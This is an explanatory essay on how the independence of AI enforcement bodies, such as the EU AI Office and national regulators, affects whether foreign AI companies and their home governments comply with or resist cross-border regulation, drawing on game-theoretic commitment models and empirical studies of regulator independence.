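# Independence of AI enforcement bodies and the credibility of cross-border regulation

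## Who enforces AI rules across borders, and what independence means

Suppose a company in California offers an AI model in Europe, and a European authority opens an investigation. The company can hand over the documents and change the model, fight the case in court, or stop offering the model in Europe. It can also publicly claim that the case is political and hope that its own government takes its side. Its choice will depend partly on the size of the likely fine and the value of the European market. It may also depend on whether the company thinks the officials are applying a law or carrying out the wishes of the politicians above them.

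The question is whether a foreign company and its home government behave differently when the executive has no power over the enforcer, or when they merely believe it has none. Lawyers and political scientists discuss this topic as regulatory independence. Here, an enforcer is any public body that investigates or penalises companies. The executive is the government of the day, including its ministers, and at EU level the European Commission in its political role. The home government is that of the country where the company has its headquarters.

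### The European enforcers

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers every company that puts an AI system or a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever the company is based (Article 2, in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, a marked-up copy of the Act published by the law firm Osborne Clarke in 2026). A general-purpose AI model, such as the model behind a chatbot, can perform many different tasks and go into many products. Data protection, competition and criminal law can also apply to foreign companies, so a single chatbot may lead to several investigations of its maker at once.

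The European Commission matters most for the large AI developers. It proposes EU laws, runs the EU's trade policy and enforces some of the rules itself. *Article 88* of the AI Act gives it exclusive power over general-purpose AI models, and it entrusts the work to its AI Office. Under the definition attached to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, the Office is a "function" of the Commission rather than a separate agency, and any mention of the Office in the Act counts as a mention of the Commission. The Office therefore answers to the commissioners, who are politicians nominated by the national governments. The Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say on questions of law.

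*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) sets out the sequence of powers the Office has over models. The Office can first demand documents and, if they do not settle the matter, evaluate the model itself, with access to the source code. It can then request measures, the harshest being that the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under *Article 101* in the European Commission's online text, the Commission can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion.

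The powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September, when a journalist asked about incidents involving OpenAI's AI agents, a Commission spokesman replied that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with actual incidents.

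Since an amendment in July 2026, *Article 75* in the European Commission's text has also given the Office sole charge of two groups of finished AI systems, with some exceptions. The first is systems whose maker also built the underlying model, such as a chatbot running on its developer's own model. The second is systems that are, or are part of, very large online platforms and search engines. Fines for these systems can be higher. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75c AI Act Non-compliance, fines and periodic penalty payments* refers the Office to the general scale of penalties in RGPD's *Article 99*, under which a company that engages in a practice the Act bans can be fined up to 7% of turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher.

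The Commission can also use two other laws. The Digital Services Act regulates online platforms, with fines of up to 6% of turnover. The Digital Markets Act regulates the largest "gatekeeper" companies, with fines of up to 10%, or 20% for repeated violations. These figures come from *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026), a policy brief from Bruegel, a Brussels economic think tank. Neither law is specifically about AI, but in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation of the social network X under the Digital Services Act over manipulated sexual images connected with its Grok tool (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

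National market surveillance authorities check the AI systems that fall outside the Commission's remit. They can demand documentation, data sets and source code, order corrections, and impose fines on the same scale, up to 7%. Who oversees these authorities varies by country, and for much of 2026 it was often unclear who the authorities were. In March, Marcelin's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026) found that the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for eight of the 27 member states. Ireland's entry in the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* was a government minister.

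Data protection authorities enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which matters to AI companies because they train and run models on personal data. An authority can order a company to stop processing the data and fine it up to 4% of worldwide turnover. No minister may give the authority instructions, and its decisions can be appealed in the national courts. When a case concerns several EU countries, their authorities must work together under the one-stop shop procedure, led by the authority in the country where the company has its main European establishment.

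Competition authorities pursue cartels and abuses of market power. They can search offices and fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. EU law forbids ministers to instruct national competition authorities in individual antitrust cases. The Commission is also the competition authority at EU level, and the commissioners themselves make the decisions.

Prosecutors apply criminal law, most of which legislators wrote without AI in mind. They can search premises, seize computers and summon managers for questioning. They can charge people as well as companies, so the highest penalty may be prison, though a court has to impose it. In many countries a justice minister oversees the prosecution service, but the minister's power to direct individual cases varies considerably. The Paris investigation of X and Grok is an example of enforcement by prosecutors.

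### Four things people mean by independence

People who argue about whether an enforcer is independent often mean different things by "independent". Formal independence is insulation written into law, such as fixed terms of office, protection from dismissal, no duty to take instructions, and a separate budget. Actual independence is the degree to which the enforcer's decisions are free of the executive's influence. Perceived independence is how free of that influence the company, its home government and the public believe the decisions are. Exposure to instruction is a narrower concept, meaning a legal structure in which the executive could direct the decision in a specific case, whether or not it ever has.

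These come apart quite easily, as some invented countries will show.

Country A's AI authority has only formal independence. Its head has a seven-year term and a separate budget, and the statute forbids ministers to interfere. But the head hopes to become a minister and quietly drops any case that the prime minister dislikes. Newspapers have reported this, and nobody believes the authority is independent.

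In Country B the AI inspectors are civil servants in the ministry of industry, and the minister may order them to open or close any case. No minister has done so in thirty years, so the inspectors are highly independent in practice, but the law does not protect them from instruction. A foreign company's lawyer who reads the statute will see that the minister is in charge, and will probably advise the client that the minister is the person to worry about.

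In Country C, the minister can direct the authority's cases and regularly does so by telephone. Foreign companies still perceive the authority as independent because it has a good reputation from its earlier work as a telecoms regulator and publishes long, carefully reasoned decisions.

A well-protected authority can also be exposed to instruction. If one added clause in Country A's statute let the minister direct any case that touches national security, the authority would keep its fixed terms and its budget, but the minister could instruct it in the cases most likely to involve a large foreign AI company.

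A lawyer can quickly tell from the statute whether an enforcer is formally independent and whether others can give it instructions. Actual independence is much harder to establish, partly because an enforcer can yield to pressure by doing nothing. Bruegel points out that outsiders can hardly prove the Commission should have opened a case it never opened, since the parties hold the relevant information. Bruegel worries that the Commission will go easy on American companies for fear of tariffs, and equally that it will punish them unfairly in the belief that this will make Europe less dependent on foreign technology. As of March 2026, Bruegel had found no evidence that the Commission had enforced its digital laws incorrectly. A foreign company has more money at stake than an outside researcher, but it too sees little beyond the statute and the record of past cases, and has to guess whether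 the enforcer is actually independent.

Independence from the executive is also easily confused with independence from industry. An authority that ministers cannot influence may still be lenient with the companies it supervises, because its staff hope to work for them or because the companies lobby well. Bruegel cites a 2019 study of American banking by Lambert, in which regulators were 44.7% less likely to start enforcement actions against banks that lobbied them. Such leniency is a failure of independence, but a foreign company under investigation is unlikely to complain about it.

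Impartiality is distinct from independence and means treating the parties alike, including foreign and domestic companies. A prosecutor whom nobody can instruct may privately dislike American technology firms, while a ministry official under daily instruction may apply the same checklist to everyone. The AI Act seems to distinguish the two, since *Article 70* in the European Commission's text requires national authorities to act "independently, impartially and without bias", which would be redundant if the words meant the same. When a company says that an enforcer is not independent, it often means that the enforcer is not impartial, and this requires a different remedy because longer terms of office do not reduce bias.

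An independent enforcer can still be accountable to a court. Under Article 101, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine that the Commission has imposed on a model provider. This review does not reduce independence in the sense used here, because the judges are not part of the executive. The EU already has enforcers of this kind. Bruegel describes the European Securities and Markets Authority, which supervises credit rating agencies and can fine them, as legally accountable only to the Court of Justice.

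### What the company does

"Compliance" also covers several responses to enforcement. A company can comply with the substance of a rule by changing the model, removing the feature or stopping the conduct that broke it. It can cooperate with the procedure by answering questions, giving access and attending hearings. It can contest the case in court. And it can make a political-motive claim, a public statement that the enforcement action serves political or national aims rather than the law. Home governments make such claims too, with or without the company.

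European law treats procedural breaches separately from substantive ones. Article 101 lists refusing to provide a document or access to a model as an infringement in itself, with the same 3% ceiling as a breach of the underlying rules. For finished AI systems that the AI Office supervises, Article 75a lets the Office ask for information by "simple request" or by formal decision. A company may decline a simple request, but any answer it gives must be true. It must comply with a formal decision or risk a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. A company can face action over procedure before anyone has ruled on the substance. Sorainen (2026), a law firm, reports the Commission's preliminary view that the shopping platform Temu failed to comply with several requests for information about its EU activities, IT systems and business records, and may have obstructed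 the investigation by doing so.

A company can pay the fine and change its product while challenging the decision in court, so going to court is not necessarily defiance, though it is sometimes taken that way. By asking judges to decide, the company treats the dispute as a legal matter, even when it argues that the enforcer was biased. Withdrawing from the market is harder to classify because it ends the breach without changing the product, and the company can present it as obedience or protest.

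In July 2026, the European Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act over its search engine and app store. *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices* (Superville and Binkley, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports that President Trump announced a trade investigation of the EU the next day for "robbing" American companies. The claim of a political motive came from Google's home government. Google's spokesman was much milder, saying that the company had worked hard to comply with the law, had expressed concerns about the effects of recent decisions, and appreciated the administration's engagement.

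Testing whether independence makes a difference therefore requires looking at each of the four responses separately. Public statements are the easiest response to observe, but perhaps the least informative about what a company is doing. A company may denounce a prosecutor in public while its lawyers deliver every document on time, or it may avoid public criticism and still change nothing.

### Why the border matters

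A domestic enforcer that meets resistance can send people to the company's head office, but a European enforcer dealing with a Californian company mostly cannot. Article 75a lets the AI Office's inspectors enter business premises "located in the Union", which for a foreign developer may mean a sales office and a few lawyers. The training records, the engineers and the executives who took the decisions are elsewhere. The Office can examine a model remotely, but for other evidence it needs the cooperation of the company or the home government, which may be unwilling to help. A prosecutor has the same difficulty with a manager who stays in their home country. The enforcer still has power over the company's European assets and its access to the European market, which gives it strong leverage but is poorly suited to obtaining a particular document.

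A company fined in its own country can lobby, sue and complain to the newspapers. If a foreign regulator fines it, the company may also have the backing of its home government, which can hurt the regulator's country. In his announcement about the Google fine, Trump predicted "a substantial TARIFF" on the EU and asserted that the penalties would be "entirely reversed". Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 allows a US president to tax imports from countries whose trade practices count as unreasonable or discriminatory.

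Threats of this kind have worked before. Bruegel gives two examples. In 2021 the Commission suspended work on an EU-wide digital levy under American pressure, and in 2024 it dropped sovereignty requirements from a planned certification scheme for cloud services after the United States had threatened to shut European companies out of its government procurement. Both were decisions about making rules, where people expect the Commission to act politically, so they are weaker evidence of how it would behave during a case against a named company. But they do show that the pressure falls on the executive. A tariff on steel costs steelmakers money and gives the executive a problem, while the officials reading a chatbot's safety documentation lose nothing. The pressure affects the case only if the executive can and will pass it on to those officials.

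## The argument that an insulated enforcer is more credible

Because foreign pressure falls on the executive, a country could try to protect its enforcement cases by giving them to a body the executive does not control.

1. A government that can drop a case may do so when another country threatens something it values more, such as its steel exports.
2. Foreign companies and their home governments know this.
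3. Carrying out a threat hurts the home government too, so threatening pays only if somebody on the other side can drop the case.
4. If the government has no power to stop the enforcer, threatening the government cannot end the case.
5. The home government therefore stops making threats. The company, with no prospect of rescue, complies more often and puts less effort into presenting the case as political.

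There is decent evidence for the first two steps. It includes the digital levy, the cloud scheme and the Commission's retreat in 2012 from extending its emissions trading system to flights from outside the EU. Bruegel's *It is time for an independent European Digital Authority* (2025) attributes that retreat to trade threats. Bruegel also reports that by November 2025 the United States was openly asking for concessions on digital rules in return for lower steel tariffs, so it evidently thinks the EU can trade the rules away. The later steps rest more on reasoning than on observation, and most of the disagreement is about them.

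The last step of the argument has some separate support. A company may call a case political because it sincerely suspects protectionism, and an enforcer outside the executive has no industrial policy to promote. Bruegel found that Commission documents on digital and related policies used the words "protect European" an average of four times a year from 2000 to 2019 and 48 times a year from 2020 to 2025. This count proves nothing about any particular case, but a foreign company's lawyers could cite it to support a claim of protectionism.

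### Where the idea comes from

The idea that a government can gain by giving up a power comes from economics. Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that a government that always does what is best at the moment can end up worse off than one that follows a fixed rule, even if it means well and understands the economy perfectly. One of their examples is a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody built houses there, but once the houses exist, levees are worth their cost. People foresee this and build even if the government announces that it will never pay for levees, because they have no reason to believe it.

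In the two-period version, the government sets policies π₁ and π₂, people make decisions x₁ and x₂, and S measures how well society does. The functions X₁ and X₂ give people's decisions, and x₁ depends partly on the π₂ that people expect. A government that waits until the second period treats x₁ as settled and chooses π₂ so that

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

A government that could bind itself beforehand would add another term to the left-hand side:

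∂X₁/∂π₂ · (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁).

The extra term represents the effect of the expected later policy on people's earlier decisions. In enforcement, x₁ could be a company's early decision whether to make its model comply, and π₂ the government's later decision to pursue or drop a case under pressure. Dropping the case may be the better choice once the pressure arrives, but a company that expects this has less reason to comply.

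Kydland and Prescott favoured fixed rules. Enforcement cannot run on rules alone, because somebody has to judge the evidence, so the usual remedy is to delegate the decision. Majone (2000), in *The Credibility Crisis of Community Regulation*, made this case for the EU. Elected majorities make weak long-term promises because their time in office is limited and the next majority may undo their policies. They can make a promise more credible by delegating the policy to an agency whose head cares more about the statutory goal than the government does. The model is the economist Kenneth Rogoff's central banker, who dislikes inflation more than politicians do and therefore keeps it low when they would be tempted not to. Majone expected the Commission to have the same difficulty making credible long-term promises as any elected government as it became more political and more dependent on the European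 Parliament.

A credible commitment is a promise or threat that others believe because the party making it has given up the power to go back on it. Bruegel uses the game theorists' phrase "burning the bridge" for this. The phrase refers to an army that cannot retreat, which others therefore expect to stay.

### Bruegel's enforcement game

Bruegel modelled the argument as a game between the EU and the US. The EU chooses whether to enforce its digital rules against an American company, and the US chooses whether to impose a tariff. Enforcement gives the EU a benefit of B and the US a loss of L. A tariff starts a trade war, in which the EU loses D_EU and the US loses D_US. Bruegel assumes that B is greater than L and that D_EU is greater than B, so the EU would lose more from a trade war than it would gain from enforcing.

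Bruegel does not assign numbers to these variables. If B = 4, L = 2, D_EU = 6 and D_US = 3, the payoffs are as follows, with the EU's first.

| | US imposes a tariff | US imposes no tariff |
|---|---|---|
| **EU enforces** | −2, −5 | 4, −2 |
| **EU does not enforce** | −6, −3 | 0, 0 |

Without threats, the EU does better by enforcing, whether the US imposes a tariff (−2 rather than −6) or not (4 rather than 0). The US does better without a tariff, whether the EU enforces (−2 rather than −5) or not (0 rather than −3). So the EU enforces and the US imposes no tariff, which gives the EU 4 and the US −2.

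Now suppose the US commits to imposing a tariff whenever the EU enforces, even though the tariff would also hurt the US. The EU then gets −2 if it enforces and 0 if it doesn't, so it drops the case and the US never has to impose the tariff. Compared with the first outcome, the EU is 4 worse off and the US is 2 better off.

If instead the EU has already handed the case to an enforcer it cannot stop, the bottom row of the table disappears. The US then chooses a payoff of −2 over −5. The payoffs are again 4 for the EU and −2 for the US, which is the whole benefit of insulation in the model.

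Both sides may also have committed themselves, in which case the enforcer carries on, the US imposes its tariff, and the result is −2 and −5. Bruegel argues briefly that the US would find it increasingly untenable to keep up a policy that leaves it with its worst payoff. That may be right in the long run, but in a single round the EU is also worse off than if it had given in, so timing matters a great deal. Delegating visibly before any threat gives the US a reason not to commit itself, whereas delegating after an American president has publicly promised retaliation may just lead to the outcome that hurts both sides. A US commitment that harms the US itself is plausible. Bruegel points to the 2025 American tariffs on cars from Canada and Mexico, which brought significant losses to American manufacturers.

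The effect of this risk can be estimated with a calculation that goes beyond Bruegel's brief. If p is the probability that the US will retaliate even against an unstoppable enforcer, delegation gives the EU an average payoff of 4 − 6p, compared with 0 from yielding. Delegation is better when p is below B/D_EU, or about 0.67. Repetition helps the EU, since the EU loses 2 when the US retaliates but gains 4 in the next case that the US lets pass.

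### Beliefs about who can stop the case

In Bruegel's game, each side knows whether the other has restricted its own options. In practice, the US has to guess whether a European executive could stop a given enforcer. The illustration below extends the game to include this uncertainty, using the same invented numbers. It is not part of Bruegel's analysis.

Let q be the probability, in the eyes of the US, that the executive can stop the enforcer. Suppose that an executive with this power always gives in to a threat, and that the US must carry out any threat that fails, because otherwise nobody would believe the next one. Without a threat, the case goes ahead and the US loses L = 2. With a threat, it loses nothing with probability q and L + D_US = 5 with probability 1 − q. Threatening is therefore better when

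(1 − q)(L + D_US) < L, which means q > D_US/(L + D_US) = 3/5 = 0.6.

The condition depends only on what the US believes about the enforcer. Suppose a minister could stop any case with a phone call, but the US puts q at 0.2. The US makes no threat, and the case goes ahead without foreign pressure. Now suppose nobody can stop the enforcer, but the US puts q at 0.8. The US makes the threat, the enforcer carries on, and the two sides get −2 and −5. The US therefore decides whether to make a threat based on how independent the enforcer appears, and the enforcer's actual independence affects only what happens after that. An enforcer that is independent but doesn't appear so gets the worst result in the short run, although each failed threat should also lower q.

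The company has a similar calculation to make. Say that complying costs it 100. Taking the political route, by lobbying its home government and campaigning in public, costs 10. If the executive then drops the case, the company pays nothing more. If the campaign fails, it pays a further 160: the original 100 for complying after all, and 60 for the delay and a larger fine. The political route is cheaper when

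10 + 160(1 − q) < 100, which means q > 0.4375, or about 0.44.

Here q is the company's own estimate, and the calculation assumes that the home government always helps when asked, which it may not. At q = 0.5, the company would want its government to make a threat that the government would not think worth making. If the company expects help only half the time, its chance of success is q/2, and the political route is worth taking only when q exceeds 0.875.

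The company's threshold also rises with the penalty. If failure cost 300 instead of 160, q would have to exceed 0.7. An enforcer can therefore discourage the political route by making delay expensive, without becoming more independent.

There is some evidence that companies treat law and diplomacy as alternatives. According to Brookings' *Commercial diplomacy and political risk*, investors are less likely to file formal arbitration cases against a foreign state when their own government has a strong diplomatic presence that can help them negotiate informally. Majone also wanted Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, to be both independent in practice and "seen to be independent". Eurostat is a department of the Commission, and he thought this had created the impression that its independence was sometimes compromised.

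### An independent prosecutor who gave way

A British bribery case provides an unusually detailed test, although the company was British and the threats came from its customer's government. According to the English High Court's judgment in *Corner House Research v Director of the Serious Fraud Office* (2008), the Serious Fraud Office was investigating payments by the arms manufacturer BAE Systems in connection with aircraft sales to Saudi Arabia. In November 2005, BAE's solicitors wrote to the Attorney General that the investigation would damage relations with Saudi Arabia and almost certainly lose Britain its largest export contract in a decade. The Attorney General and the Office's director refused to stop the investigation.

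In 2006, when the investigators were about to obtain Swiss bank records, Saudi representatives told the prime minister's chief of staff that unless the investigation ended, Britain would lose a contract for Typhoon fighters and its close intelligence relationship with Saudi Arabia. The government did not formally admit that this threat was made, but asked the judges to decide the case as if it had been. The British ambassador told the director that British lives were at risk. The director ended the investigation that December.

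The High Court held that this was unlawful, and part of its reasoning is very close to the commitment argument. It said that giving in would encourage others to make similar threats, and that if the Saudis had known the courts would strike down any surrender, the threat "might never have been uttered". In July 2008 the House of Lords, then the highest court, overturned the ruling. As the New Law Journal's *Law Reports* (2008) record, Lord Bingham found that the director had kept the decision in his own hands and could lawfully give more weight to protecting lives than to pursuing the case. He also mentioned evidence that the Saudis found it hard to accept that the prime minister could not stop the investigation.

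The Saudi side's disbelief fits the model well, since a high q produces a threat. The director's decision to stop fits less well. Ministers pressed him hard, but nobody gave him an order, and he stopped because he was worried about the same consequences as they were. An enforcer that no one can instruct may still be open to persuasion. For the argument to work, the enforcer must also care about something narrower than the national interest, as Rogoff's central banker does, or the law must forbid it to consider the harm that the other side threatens.

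Article 5 of the OECD's anti-bribery convention says that economic interest and relations with other states must not influence bribery investigations, and the director held out for about a year against warnings about exports, diplomacy and security. He gave way only when he was convinced that people might die. A threat to withdraw military or intelligence cooperation might give an AI regulator a comparable reason to give way, but a tariff on cars hardly would.

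### Whether a legislature can bind itself

Delegation may also just move the power to stop a case to the legislature. The legislature that created an enforcer can abolish it, cut its budget or rewrite its mandate, so a foreign government can threaten the legislature instead. McCallum (1995), in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, raised this objection to contracts between governments and central banks, arguing that they "merely relocate" the motive for breaking a promise rather than remove it.

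*How Delegation Improves Commitment* (Perino 2008) responds to this challenge by assuming that undoing a delegation costs a government as much as undoing any other law. In the model, a government promises a company a payment T for completing a project. Each unit of payment costs the public λ, and repealing the law that contains the promise costs c. The company believes the promise only if λT ≤ c, because otherwise the government would rather repeal the law than pay. Delegation adds nothing when everyone knows the best policy in advance, so McCallum is right in that case. But if the best policy depends on later news, a delegate who responds to the news reduces the disadvantage of being bound, so the government is willing to bind itself more tightly. Enforcement looks more like the second case, since nobody can know beforehand which companies will break the rules or how badly.

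In Bruegel's game, the EU gets −2 if it enforces under a committed US threat and 0 if it doesn't, so it would gain 2 by stopping its own enforcer. The delegation therefore survives only if undoing it carries a penalty greater than 2. If the US doubles the harm it threatens, to D_EU = 12, the gain from stopping the enforcer rises to 8, so a statute strong enough to protect the enforcer from the first threat may not protect it from the second.

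How hard it is to undo a delegation depends largely on how many people have to agree. In *The limits of delegation*, Keefer and Stasavage (2003) found that central bank independence was more likely to make monetary policy credible in countries with several veto players, political actors who can each block a change in the law. The European Central Bank is an extreme case because, as Majone notes, its status rests on a treaty that the member states can generally amend only unanimously. Ordinary EU legislation is easier to change. The July 2026 amendment of the AI Act took about eight months from proposal to law, and a tariff dispute can easily last that long. Legislators may also keep some control over the powers they delegate. Franchino (2002) analysed 601 provisions of EU legislation and found, to his surprise, that statutory constraints were more closely associated with powers delegated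 for credibility than with powers delegated for efficiency.

Still, eight months of public argument in the Parliament and among the national governments is a much bigger obstacle than a telephone call. The commitment only has to make giving in slow and embarrassing enough that the other side doubts it will happen.

### Threats and accusations that pay anyway

A more awkward difficulty is that the threat may not be meant to stop the case. Bruegel concedes that the US might retaliate against an independent authority's decisions, but replies that it would get nothing in return. In January 2026 the State Department threatened Britain over an investigation by Ofcom, a regulator whose cases the British government cannot stop. Bruegel calls that threat empty, but the State Department made it despite Ofcom's independence.

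One explanation is that retaliation is popular at home. Let A be what the US administration gains with its own voters by carrying out a threat. The threshold for threatening then becomes (D_US − A)/(L + D_US − A). With A = 2, it falls from 0.6 to one third. If A is greater than 3, the administration gains more from the tariff than it loses, so it benefits from threatening even at q = 0, and no reform of the enforcer would change that.

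Retaliation can also reach companies and people outside the executive. According to Bruegel, President Trump threatened in August 2025 to sanction officials who enforce the Digital Services Act. In December 2025 the American trade representative threatened European companies such as Spotify, SAP and Mistral, and the US imposed visa restrictions on Thierry Breton, a former commissioner, as Bruegel notes. The head of an independent agency may have American relatives or an American bank account, and a clause barring instructions from ministers does not protect against retaliation through either.

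Claims of political motive are even easier to make. A company that accuses a regulator of censorship or protectionism may be speaking to its users, its shareholders or politicians at home from whom it wants something unrelated, even if it has no hope of stopping the case. A defender of the argument can reply that the accusation will sound less plausible when the enforcer is demonstrably independent of politicians, so fewer people will act on it. This seems reasonable, but it depends on how audiences react, which the game does not include.

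The closest thing to a direct test comes from investment treaties, which let a foreign investor take a host state to independent arbitration. The treaties' architects expected diplomats to stay out of these disputes as a result. Gertz, Jandhyala and Poulsen (2018), in *Legalization, Diplomacy, and Development*, checked this with American diplomatic cables published by WikiLeaks, covering 219 disputes in 73 developing countries. They counted an American intervention as serious if officials linked the dispute to aid, trade or other benefits, discussed it with the head of state, or raised it on an official visit. Access to an independent tribunal made practically no difference, as serious interventions occurred in 30% of the 135 disputes without a treaty and 29% of the 84 with one.

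The result counts against step 5 but does not refute the whole argument. Step 4 did not hold in these disputes, because although an arbitration tribunal decides whether the investor wins, the host government can settle at any time and so can give way to diplomatic pressure. Gertz and colleagues also offer an explanation that would apply even to an enforcer that nobody could stop: helping American companies is a large part of American diplomats' work, and they are not looking for an excuse to stop. Explicit threats were rare, however. Officials linked a dispute to trade benefits in only seven of the 219 cases, and never to aid. The cables cover disputes that began between 1996 and 2010, under administrations that used tariffs much more sparingly than the present one.

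### What an unstoppable enforcer costs

Insulating an enforcer also prevents a government from stopping a case when it has a good reason to. If enforcement in a minor case would gain the EU 1 but set off a trade war that would lose it 6, a government could reasonably postpone the case until the trade talks were over, or give it up in return for something more valuable. An insulated enforcer has no authority to make that bargain, and may not know that the talks are taking place. Central banks have faced a similar problem. Mabbett describes how the veto players who protect a bank's independence can also block the cooperation with finance ministries that it needs in a financial crisis, so that independence turns into "loneliness".

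Majone accepted that politicians must sometimes be able to overrule an agency, because agencies have no special skill in balancing different public interests. He proposed letting them do so through a procedure that does them serious political damage and makes the interference plain to everyone. In the game, overruling would reduce the EU's payoff by more than the 2 it could gain by giving in to an ordinary threat, but by less than it would lose in a real emergency.

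An override that works only in emergencies gives a determined home government a reason to create an emergency. The High Court observed that if a prosecutor may lawfully yield to a grave enough threat, anyone who wants to halt an investigation has a "powerful temptation" to make the threat hard to resist.

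## Independence in law, in practice and in reputation: what studies of regulators find

The argument for insulating an enforcer assumes that a law can make it independent in practice and that foreign companies will notice. Researchers have tested both assumptions on regulators of energy, telecoms, finance, medicines and competition, mostly in Europe. AI enforcers are too new to appear in the data, and the studies offer little evidence about how a foreign company behaves during a case. They do show that a statute reveals less about an agency than one might expect.

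### Scoring a statute

In *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies*, Gilardi (2002) adapted measures of central bank independence into the index for regulators that later researchers have mostly used or revised. It has 21 questions about the law, in five groups: the agency's head, its board, its relationship with the government and parliament, its finances and organisation, and its powers. Each answer is scored from 0 to 1. For instance, a term of more than eight years for the agency's head scores 1, a five-year term 0.6, and no fixed term 0. Each group's score is the average of its answers, and the agency's total is the average of the five group scores.

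Here is how an invented AI authority would score.

| Group | The authority's rules, with Gilardi's scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Head | Seven-year term (0.80); one minister appoints (0); dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy (0.67); no other government post (1); renewable once (0.50); law requires an independent person (1) | 0.66 |
| Board | Five-year terms (0.60); cabinet appoints (0.25); same dismissal rule (0.67); no other government post (1); renewable once (0.50); no requirement of independence (0) | 0.50 |
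| Government and parliament | Statute declares the authority independent (1); annual reports to government (0.67) and parliament (0.67), for information only; nobody but a court can overturn decisions (1) | 0.84 |
| Money and organisation | Government provides the budget (0); audit office controls it (0.67); authority chooses its own structure (1); authority and government share staffing policy (0.50) | 0.54 |
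| Powers | Authority is the only regulator in its field (1) | 1.00 |

The total is 0.71. Gilardi gave Oftel, then the British telecoms regulator, 0.74 and the German medicines institute 0.21. The score was 0 where a ministry regulated directly.

If parliament let the minister overturn any of the authority's decisions, without conditions, the relevant answer would drop from 1 to 0. That answer makes up only a quarter of one of the five groups, so the total would fall by just 0.05, to 0.66, still above the French electricity regulator's 0.63. None of the 21 questions covers whether a minister may give instructions in a case that is still open, so the index is a poor guide to how exposed a regulator is to instruction.

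Gilardi admitted that any choice of weights would be arbitrary and chose equal ones for simplicity. In *Shall the law set them free?*, Hanretty and Koop (2012) instead estimated the weights from the data. They assumed that a single hidden trait, formal independence, underlies all the answers, and measured how strongly each answer reflects it. Whether the head may hold another public post was very informative, with a weight of 1.52. The source of the agency's money had a weight of only 0.13, and the question of who appoints the head fitted so badly that they dropped it. These weights describe which rules tend to occur together in statutes, so a minister who wants to punish an agency may still find it easiest to start with its budget, despite the low weight on funding.

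Gilardi examined why governments give regulators independence, and in particular whether they do it to make their policies credible. He scored the independence of 33 regulators in seven western European countries. Economic regulators, such as those for telecoms and financial markets, had considerably more independence than those for food safety and medicines, as one would expect if governments were trying to reassure investors. Countries with many veto players gave their regulators less independence. These two factors and their interaction accounted for about 47% of the variation in independence.

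If the credibility argument is right, countries that depend heavily on foreign trade and investment should also delegate more, since a government can't order foreigners to invest. Gilardi estimated an effect close to zero (a standardised coefficient of 0.027, against 0.402 for recent market opening in the same model). The test is weak because it covers only seven countries, and each has a single figure for openness however many regulators it has. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that governments design independent regulators with foreign companies in mind.

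The result on veto players is also a problem for the commitment argument, because veto players make a grant of independence hard to undo. If Gilardi is right, governments grant the most independence where they can most easily take it away.

### Signs of independence in practice

Researchers cannot observe private conversations between ministers and regulators, so they look for indirect signs of influence. *De facto independence after delegation* (Maggetti, 2007) introduced a measure of independence in practice, and a later chapter lists its indicators. These include how often people move between politics and the agency, how often the two sides are in contact, whether appointments follow party lines, and how much politicians influence the agency's budget, organisation and decisions. A parallel set covers the agency's relations with the companies it regulates.

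*The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) compared the formal independence scores of 16 European regulators with their independence from politicians in practice. Differences in the law accounted for about 5% of the differences in practice, and the relationship was not statistically significant. The German financial regulator BaFin and the Swedish competition authority appeared freer in practice than on paper, while the Swedish financial regulator and the Dutch telecoms regulator had strong statutes but little practical independence. Sixteen agencies are too few to rule out a moderate link, but someone who read only the statutes would have overestimated the independence of some agencies and underestimated that of others.

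Hanretty and Koop used a cruder measure on a much larger sample of 321 chief executives of 87 agencies in 17 western European countries. They calculated how often a new head arrived within six months of a change of government, and how quickly heads turned over in general. Britain's Office of Fair Trading scored 0.25 on the first measure, meaning that a new head followed a quarter of government changes within that period. Its turnover score of 0.16 corresponds to an average term of about six years. The Swedish environment agency scored 0 and 0.07, so no new head arrived within six months of a change of government, and heads served about 14 years on average.

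Hanretty and Koop illustrate the numbers with examples. After the Greek election of March 2004, the new government replaced the entire board of the financial markets regulator. Outright dismissals like this were rare, and governments much more often let a head's term run out. Portugal's government declined to reappoint the chairman of the competition authority, Abel Mateus, who had quarrelled with ministers over antitrust measures against former state-owned utilities. When the head of the Office of Fair Trading lost his post in 2000, some observers told the *Financial Times* that the real reason was his refusal to open inquiries that politicians wanted. If they were right, politicians had been asking for investigations where there was no evidence of wrongdoing, which would give a foreign company good reason to worry.

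The measure's obvious weakness is that an obedient head may keep the job for decades. Hanretty and Koop checked for this and found 26 heads who had served for at least 12 years. Eighteen worked at agencies where no change of government had ever brought a new head, and the biographies of the other eight did not suggest obedience. This is reassuring about very long tenures, but not about heads who give in to political pressure twice in a five-year term and leave on schedule.

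Formal and actual independence had a correlation of 0.03 in this sample. A link appeared only after Hanretty and Koop adjusted for the rule of law and the number of veto players, probably because some countries with strong statutes obey them less consistently. After the adjustment, an increase of one standard deviation in formal independence raised actual independence by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The same increase in the rule of law, roughly the difference between Spain and Britain, raised it by about 0.6 standard deviations. The effect of formal independence is somewhat fragile, since it loses statistical significance if the window after a change of government is nine or twelve months instead of six.

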